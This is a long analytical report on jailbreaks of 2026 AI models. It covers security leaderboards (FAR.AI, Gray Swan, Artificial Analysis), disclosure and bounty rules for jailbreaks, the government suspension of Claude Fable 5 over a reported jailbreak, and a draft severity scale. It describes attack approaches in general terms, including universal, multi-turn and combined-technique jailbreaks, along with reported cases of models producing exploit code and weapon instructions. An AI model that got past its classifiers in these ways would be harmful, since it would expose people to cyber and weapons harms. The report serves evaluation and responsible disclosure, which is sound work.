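The judge's errors probably raised the effective threshold for a universal jailbreak above 75 percent. When the team checked the judge against human labels for 600 responses, it had missed 23.6 percent of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of failures. If those rates applied evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75, since 0.764 × 0.98 + 0.023 × 0.02 ≈ 0.75. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Missed successes are less of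 a concern for the strongest models, because reviewers found no real jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They first labeled five of the GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks but reversed all five in a second, blind review. That review covered only cases where people and the judge had disagreed, so it could raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Their result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore covers only fixed attacks, and they acknowledge that the omitted attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI calls its test a minimum standard, and a model that passes may still be insecure.

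The team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29 and the other three models in the week of July 13. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies released new models and to add open-weight models later. In November, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July results, though Google and OpenAI had released newer models by then.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan publishes scores for more recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026 the tracker had results for 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Each score is the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores were 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon's were 5.7 and 6.2 percent.

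An attacker who keeps trying can usually succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. If attempts were independent and all requests equally hard, an attacker making 50 attempts would succeed at least once 51 percent of the time at a rate of 1.4 percent per attempt, and 95 percent of the time at 5.7 percent. Requests differ in difficulty, so the real figures are probably lower. A model could also have a score of a few percent here and no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, because an attack that works only occasionally falls far short of that test's threshold of 75 percent of requests.

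Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In the contest of November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 1,179 of the participants broke at least one model. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts every message as an attempt, so a participant who first succeeds on the 30th message has a success rate of about 3 percent. The rates are useful for comparing models within a contest, but they greatly understate a persistent attacker's chance of success.

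Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it measures. It advertises testing and security software to AI companies and other businesses in *Research-First AI Security*, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* it offers developers findings they can cite when they release a model. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. These ties don't show that the scores favor OpenAI, and hiding the models' names makes favoritism in the contests harder. But Gray Swan keeps its benchmark requests private, so outsiders can't rerun the test to check.

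### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, introduced a broader score on December 1. The score combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. It is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refused everything would still lose points.

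The Artificial Analysis index is more useful than an attack success rate to someone choosing a model for a product, but less useful for judging resistance to jailbreaks. If the index rises, the model may be refusing more harmful requests or just answering more harmless ones. Most of the component tests are also older than the models, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

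Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their companies' own services, which include safety filters, and runs open-weight models without them. This fairly reflects what an attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But if a closed model does better, readers can't tell from the comparison whether its training or its filters are responsible.

NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index, with support from Gray Swan, Cisco, CrowdStrike and others. Several of these partners build models, and several sell AI security products, so the industry had a say in which risks the project covers. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which gives partners less room to shape the results.

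### Harder models or weaker tests

FAR.AI's comparison is good evidence that some models resist known attacks much better than others. The combinations that produced no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 produced hundreds on Grok 4.5, so the attacks were strong enough to break a current flagship model. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports a similar gap on a security vendor's leaderboard, where Fable 5 entered at the top in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

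The comparison is less informative about progress. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so its test couldn't detect any improvement in the models that replaced them. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the expert's universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to none, but the number in each of the other four areas stayed about the same or rose.

The effort needed to break a model is better evidence of a trend. Davies reported in late 2025 that the time to break some models had risen from minutes to hours. On the podcast, Gleave said that breaking OpenAI's or Anthropic's models now takes a determined expert weeks. These estimates come from different testers with different tasks, but both groups attack models for a living and can adapt their attacks as they go.

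Gleave spent about a decade arguing that attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders can win when an attacker needs detailed help over a long exchange, because the jailbreak has to keep working for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it. He is much less optimistic about requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, which are common in programming.

The improvement is also limited to certain companies and subjects. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. Even Grok and Gemini resisted attacks well in biology, which Gleave attributes partly to companies starting there. He says safeguards need roughly a year of work before use, so the other areas may catch up.

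Some apparent progress could come from an easier test. Cisco found that 2.74 percent of single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, compared with 24.68 percent of multi-turn attacks. Comparing an older model's multi-turn rate with GPT-5.4's single-message rate could therefore show a large improvement where there was none. Scores can also improve because a model has learned a test's attacks. Grok 4.7 High ranks third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* with a security score of 93.31, although Grok 4.5 had entered at the bottom. Grok's developer may have strengthened its safeguards considerably, or the newer model may only have learned to resist the leaderboard's attacks.

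### What secrecy costs

Private test requests keep developers from training on a benchmark, but readers have to trust the tester that the requests are really forbidden and that the judge was right. FAR.AI published its method and error rates but removed details of the successful jailbreaks and withheld some attacks. Governments, AI developers and established security researchers can request the full report, so at least some outsiders can check it.

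Testers who work with companies get better access, but the arrangement complicates their public rankings. FAR.AI describes itself in *We are committed to transparency* as a nonprofit that relies on philanthropic funding, and it also attacks models for AI companies. It had tested Anthropic's newer classifiers months before it ranked Anthropic's Fable 5 as one of the two strongest models. If Anthropic used FAR.AI's findings to fix its classifiers, Fable 5 would have had an advantage in FAR.AI's test. The fixes would still protect users, but a test by a team that had never worked with Anthropic would be more independent.

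Even testers with special access have little time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the outside groups that tested one company's models before release, including FAR.AI and Gray Swan. The longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks. If a determined expert now needs weeks to break the strongest models, a tester could easily run out of time first, and the company could truthfully report that outside experts had found no universal jailbreak.

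## How researchers report attacks to AI companies

Someone who jailbreaks a company's model has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the maker privately and giving it time to respond before they publish. Large AI companies accept reports of conventional security flaws through this process, but most exclude jailbreaks from it.

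### Coordinated disclosure in software

The researcher first sends the maker a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, often including a working example. The maker confirms receipt, checks the report and decides how serious the flaw is. They then agree on an embargo, during which the researcher keeps the details private while the maker writes a patch. Once the patch is out and users have had a chance to install it, the researcher publishes the finding and gets credit. If the maker ignores the report, the researcher can publish when the embargo ends, which gives the maker a reason to act.

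Embargoes have traditionally lasted a few months, but some are shorter. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* covers flaws the company finds in other organizations' software. Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out.

When a flaw affects several companies' products, the researcher can ask a coordinator to contact them all. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988. It can also give the flaw a CVE number, a standard label that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Jailbreaks usually have only the names that authors give them, and Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for one attack, GCG.

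### Why jailbreaks are a poor fit

A software patch usually removes the reported flaw. A company can train its model to refuse a reported jailbreak, or train a filter to catch it, but a variation may still work because the model keeps the hazardous knowledge. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products and collected their reasons for rejecting certain reports. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks was that a full fix "may be completely infeasible".

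Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both positions could be right, since blocking a known jailbreak is much easier than removing the weakness behind it. But if so, a researcher has no obvious way to tell when the problem is solved and the embargo can end.

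One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. The researcher then has to wait for the slowest company to fix its model or publish while that model is still vulnerable.

Companies and researchers often disagree about how severe a jailbreak is. A typical software flaw lets an attacker harm another user, for example by reading that person's files, but Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Any victims would be people outside the conversation, so the researcher has to persuade the company that the model's answer would help someone hurt them. If the answer is about weapons, making that case takes an expert in the subject.

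Jailbreaks can also be hard to reproduce. If one works only occasionally, an engineer who tries it a few times may see it fail every time. Meta gave inconsistent reproduction as a reason for rejecting some AI reports. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, suggest that researchers state how often the bad output appears. The engineer would then know how many attempts to make.

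Finally, a jailbreak may be only a few sentences of text, and publishing them gives readers a working attack. Someone who reports a software flaw can often describe it without publishing an exploit, although attackers sometimes work one out from the description or the patch. Leaving the prompt out of a jailbreak paper offers only some protection, since AI agents can rebuild some attacks from a paper's description.

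### What researchers do in practice

Attack papers often include an ethics statement explaining how the authors weighed the risks and whether they told the companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported no settled standard for these decisions among people who test AI systems. Testers differed on whether and when to notify a company, and on whether to release their findings, methods or prompts. Some shared results only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce. The paper draws on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common each choice was.

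Later projects still differ in what they withhold. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret, for example, whereas Fang and colleagues released working code.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put its disclosure rules in writing in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* classifies universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, so Transluce normally tells the AI company about them before publishing. It will generally wait no more than 60 days, unless both sides agree to an extension and the company is making an honest effort to fix the problem. For most other bad behavior, such as flattery or manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to give advance notice. One consideration is whether early publication would help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much.

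Transluce may also withhold some attack prompts from the company and use them later to check whether a fix works beyond the examples the company has seen.

Some findings take much longer to appear. In August 2026, 0DIN (2026), a bounty program for AI flaws, published an entry on a jailbreak of three Claude models. 0DIN rated the jailbreak's severity as low and listed a disclosure date almost a year before publication. By August, Anthropic had released several newer models, so the entry was of little use to someone deciding whether to trust the current one.

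Companies don't always answer researchers' reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI. He attached screenshots that included redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions, but got only an automated reply. Piao and colleagues recount an older case in which researchers told several companies about an attack that used invisible characters to mislead the companies' language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

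Gleave has personal contacts at the companies, and they listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable and don't promise to act. These are only a few cases, and researchers whose reports went smoothly have less reason to write about them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain why some reports go unanswered, because a record showing that a company knew about a risk could help someone sue it for negligence. They don't show that this fear kept a company from answering any particular report. An understaffed safety team could also leave emails unanswered.

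### Reporting routes and bounty terms

Piao and colleagues found that 36 percent of the 264 companies had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. Of the 14 that took a position on prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it. Companies are probably more willing to accept these reports because prompt injection can harm their own customers. The study's data end in August 2025, before some of the programs below existed.

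Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how reporting worked in August 2026. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and has struggled to report them, and Gleave runs an organization that tests models for companies and governments and would benefit from better access. But their account of what companies accept is easy to compare with the companies' published terms. The table combines their account with those terms.

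| Route | Are jailbreaks accepted? | Payment for a jailbreak | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal ones, from approved applicants | $50,000 | Nondisclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | No | None | – |
| Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Universal ones, from approved applicants | Yes | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
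| Anthropic's program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Yes, from anyone | None | No agreement to sign; researcher coordinates timing |
| Anthropic's main bug bounty | No, but an email address is available | None | – |
| Google | No; users can give feedback in the product | None | – |
| SpaceXAI | No, but an email address is available | None | – |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or to learn whether anyone had acted on the report. A user can only flag a particular response or submit a legal complaint.

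They overstate one point when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. In the May 2026 terms of its main bug bounty, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks but asked people to email them to a dedicated address. It also promised to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but the terms don't make clear whether that promise covers those emails.

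In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that aren't conventional security flaws. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people who find them to private programs for particular kinds of harm.

One of those programs covers biology. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of its test questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the program permanent, with applications open all year. The company may also give smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion.

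OpenAI pays more for the worst software flaws than for jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional finding can earn a base payment of up to $100,000. However, the usual limit on the base payment for a critical flaw in a core product is $30,000, less than the reward for a universal jailbreak in biology. The larger difference is in access, because OpenAI pays for a jailbreak only if it has already accepted the finder into the program and the jailbreak covers a subject the company has chosen.

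### What secrecy hides

People who join OpenAI's biology program sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Under the April terms, the NDA covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar rule from Anthropic's weapons program, under which participants need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

Under these rules, the public learns only what the company chooses to announce. Participants can't publish how many universal jailbreaks they found, describe their methods even in general terms, or reveal how long the fixes took. If they find none, outsiders may not learn how many people tried or how many hours they spent. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 was much more informative because the company reported the number of participants, their hours and their successes.

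An NDA may also affect who takes part. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 program, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the secrecy, and one who was interested in the subject thought signing an NDA was a lot to ask. These comments don't show how many skilled people stayed away, but if the best attackers refuse to sign, a program that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the model is secure.

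Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements don't clearly allow a participant to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyberattack jailbreaks explicitly permits this. The company set it up after the US government intervened over Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the program's openness to that pressure. The timing fits, but Anthropic may also consider biology more dangerous to discuss. Defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, whereas instructions for a biological weapon could remain useful for years.

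Anthropic's main bug bounty is less secretive but still lets the company control when flaws are disclosed. In its terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing. The terms refer researchers to the general disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the program, but set no deadline of their own for the confirmation. When Anthropic reports flaws to other organizations, it works to its own 30- and 45-day targets.

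### The call for a safe harbor

Researchers who test a commercial model without permission risk losing their accounts. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended the accounts of good-faith researchers. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material lost several accounts without warning or a refund. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most other cases to protect the people involved, so readers can't check whether those suspensions were justified.

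The threat of losing access also affected which models people studied. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, partly because a company can't cut off access to a model that researchers have already downloaded. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their discussions left out people who were too worried to do the research.

Researchers also face some legal risk in the US. A company could sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect a researcher from prosecution. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging people for good-faith security research may not cover every jailbreak test.

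Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed accepted disclosure rules, and the company couldn't decide alone who had acted in good faith. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could hear appeals after a suspension.

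Criminals might pretend to be researchers to get protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a person's conduct, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for account bans, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, but a company has to decide quickly whether to block a user who is asking about nerve agents. Advance approval would help, though it would favor people at well-known institutions.

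OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the exact limits remained unclear. In its 2026 terms, Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its rules, but it alone still decides whether they acted in good faith. It doesn't promise to leave their accounts open, and it's unclear whether the terms protect someone testing jailbreaks, which the program excludes.

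The presence of a safe harbor clause is therefore weak evidence that a policy covers jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67 percent of policies that mentioned AI and in 18 percent of those that didn't. Transluce has tried to give companies a reason to go further by reserving the right to publish without advance notice if a company has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.

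### Proposals for shared reporting

In March 2025, Longpre and Appel announced a broader proposal from 34 authors. Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. Companies would protect good-faith testers and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new coordination center would send each report to every affected organization and set a date for publication.

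Some companies have since moved in this direction, though not necessarily because of the proposal. OpenAI now pays for some safety flaws, and Anthropic's cyberattack program accepts reports from anyone. Neither has opened a public, paid program for jailbreaks in general. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks in August 2026.

Zhu and colleagues have built part of the proposed reporting system. Users of their free tool, FLARE-AI, answer up to 30 questions, six of them required, and the tool then prepares one report for several recipients. Zhu and colleagues consulted people from Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC while designing it. At its release in July 2026, the tool was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. Helping with the design also didn't commit a company to act on the reports it receives.

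CERT/CC plans to connect the tool to its existing process. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, a researcher says the center could then issue CVE numbers and notify every affected company. This would make it easier to tell whether two jailbreak reports describe the same attack, if someone can decide how different a prompt must be to count as new.

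Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make some changes without waiting for a central body. An NDA would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Companies would publish their criteria for a serious jailbreak, let an independent expert hear appeals, and keep programs open all year. They would also share jailbreak data with one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have an agreement to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but the public doesn't know how much they use it.

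In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify all the affected companies and governments at once, and pay the finders. It would publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. These figures would give the public much of the information that NDAs keep secret, without giving anyone a working prompt.

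The clearinghouse would grade the companies' models, but the companies would fund its bounties and might gain influence over it. Its collection of unpatched jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. It would also need the companies' cooperation, and those that now ignore reports have the least reason to join.

### Whether to publish, delay or withhold

The case for publishing everything comes from ordinary software. Anthropic repeats the long-held view that responsible disclosure of a flaw helps defenders more than attackers when it explains why it lets Fable 5 do some security work. Publishing a jailbreak also lets other researchers test it, informs companies the finder didn't contact, and puts pressure on those that ignored a report. But a chatbot's users can't protect themselves by installing a patch, as software users can, so everyone has to wait for the developer. On an open-weight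 model, the prompt may work for as long as people keep copies of the model.

Delaying publication until a deadline gives the developer a chance to act first while keeping pressure on it to do so. The best objection is that a deadline helps only if the developer can fix the problem in time. If the company can't block a dangerous jailbreak within 60 days, publishing it on day 61 may do as much harm as publishing it at once. Transluce therefore reserves the right to withhold details that would mostly help attackers. Waiting also makes results on closed models harder to check, because the system may have changed before others can test it.

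Withholding a jailbreak prompt is easiest to justify when one successful use could kill many people. Readers can learn that a model is vulnerable without seeing the prompt, and nobody can take a prompt back after posting it. In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said they would withhold a method that worked on several companies' models. This keeps the method from criminals who can't find it themselves, but it also prevents outsiders from testing how widely the method works or whether a company has blocked it.

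Withholding an attack keeps it secret for less time if other people are likely to find the same method. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that someone else discovers it, the chance that it is still unknown to others after a year is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks by combining known techniques, so rediscovery is a serious possibility for some attacks. A researcher who withholds a prompt from the public therefore still has good reason to send it to every affected company, and those companies have good reason to fix the vulnerability even while the prompt is secret.

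## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scoring of jailbreak severity

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's commercial AI model Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline for almost three weeks. The company and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no accepted way to measure severity.

### From release to return

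Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, with classifiers that block requests and answers that look dangerous. A severe enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone the abilities Anthropic had reserved for those organizations.

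At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The order came from the Department of Commerce, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers.

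Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. According to the statement, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The statement also said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

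David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. Officials asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by any definition. Anthropic's posts of June 12 and June 30 don't mention any such request or refusal.

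The partner was Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. A person close to the White House told the news outlet Semafor that Amazon had reported the jailbreak to the government, and Anthropic confirmed on June 30 that Amazon's researchers had written the report. According to ITPro, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with officials about advanced models in general.

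The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Tom's Hardware cites another Semafor source, who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon after a dispute over autonomous weapons, though Sacks denied that earlier clashes influenced the order. If either matter did affect the decision, better evidence about the jailbreak might not have changed it.

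Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the report. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The 99 percent figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations.

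Sacks had said the administration would lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, and the order of events fits that condition. Anthropic still maintained that the jailbreak was minor.

### What outsiders could check

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said only that the jailbroken model had identified flaws. In its June 30 post, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried to get the same results from other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code.

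Anthropic described the behavior as routine defensive work that its classifiers had blocked only as a precaution. But in early July it published a list of what the classifiers were supposed to stop, which classes exploit development as high-risk. By that list, the one case with exploit code looks like a real failure of the safeguards, even if an attacker could have got the same code elsewhere.

Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the report, so readers don't know how many flaws the model found, in what software, or after how many attempts. Anthropic named the models it used for comparison but didn't give the prompts or the number of tries. It also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's agreement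 is notable because it belongs to the same department that imposed the controls, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, without test results.

Independent experts could comment on Fable 5, but without the report they couldn't assess the jailbreak behind the order. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short blog post, dismisses the model's guardrails because someone had bypassed them so quickly. The post seems to be about a jailbreak that an outsider had announced publicly rather than the one Amazon found. It treats the guardrails as a promise that nobody could use the model to create cyberattacks, so it counts a single bypass as failure, although Anthropic had said at launch that it couldn't prevent every jailbreak.

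Anthropic's spokesperson used a much stricter definition when SecurityWeek asked about a public jailbreak claim. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Persuading the model to continue after a refusal wasn't enough, according to the spokesperson, because separate classifiers would still be running. That would count as a jailbreak in most of the research literature if the model gave the forbidden answer, so a critic and the company could agree on what happened but disagree on whether it was a jailbreak.

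FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* came closest to providing independent support for Anthropic. It reported no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but FAR.AI ran the tests in July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, and used only fixed attacks.

### Why existing research couldn't settle the dispute

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three groups. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block to leave a margin for error. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in the minor group.

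Researchers have not agreed on a boundary between narrow and universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2025 bounty required answers to all ten of its questions, OpenAI's biology bounty required all five, and FAR.AI's threshold was 75 percent of 72 requests. Suppose a jailbreak works on 90 percent of all harmful requests in some area. If the test questions are a random sample and the attacker gets one try at each, the jailbreak would have a 35 percent chance of passing the ten-question test (0.9¹⁰) and a 59 percent chance of passing the five-question test (0.9⁵), and it would almost certainly pass FAR.AI's. These thresholds are little help in classifying a method that researchers have used only to find a few software flaws.

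The more important unknown is what else the method could have done. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, because weaker models could produce them too. It doesn't show that the method would have failed on harder flaws that only Mythos could find. Sacks's description of a cyberweapon assumes that it would have worked on those. Testing this would require using the method on the original Fable 5 with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other public models can't. Anthropic wrote that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't report such a test.

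Attack success rates wouldn't have helped, because they ignore what an attacker could do anyway. The relevant quantity is closer to

capability gain = chance of a successful attack with the jailbroken model − chance with the best other tools.

If an attacker would succeed 60 percent of the time with the jailbroken model and 55 percent without it, the gain is only 5 percentage points, even if the jailbreak itself works every time. Both chances depend on the attacker's skill, the target and the number of attempts, and researchers have no standard for any of these.

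The number of false alarms matters too. A model that reports five possible flaws, three of them real, is much more useful than one that reports the same three among 300. Anthropic's later draft for scoring jailbreaks gives a lower score when an expert has to sort good outputs from bad. But the results the company published in June show only whether each model could find the flaws and write the exploit code, not how many false alarms it raised.

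Benchmarks couldn't provide the baseline either. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting flaws. A perfect score can show that a model leads, but not by how much. A version of GPT-5.5 had also solved a complex cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks, so the best public alternative was very capable too.

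Even with Amazon's prompts, outsiders would have struggled to repeat the test. They had access to the original Fable 5 for about three days, before most of them knew there was a dispute. When the model came back, the new classifier blocked the technique.

Better measurements would not have settled the policy disagreement. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies would have to stop releasing new models. That seems right, since testers have found jailbreaks in every leading model. But Sacks's case rested on the unusual abilities of Mythos, and a rule for models of that kind would affect far fewer releases. Research can help officials estimate the risk from a jailbreak, but they still have to decide how much risk justifies withdrawing a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use.

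### Anthropic's draft severity scale

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common way to score jailbreaks. Within days it published an early version called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which covers only jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.

The bounty program 0DIN had already proposed a scheme for scoring jailbreaks in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, inspired by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate software flaws. One of its three main dimensions is a jailbreak's impact across different models. Anthropic's scale has no equivalent, so a jailbreak that works on six companies' models doesn't automatically score higher than one that works on a single model.

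Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could lead to a real attack.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
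| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack one technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

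The scorer adds the four numbers, and the total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The scorer can't lower the calculated level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer can't fix it soon.

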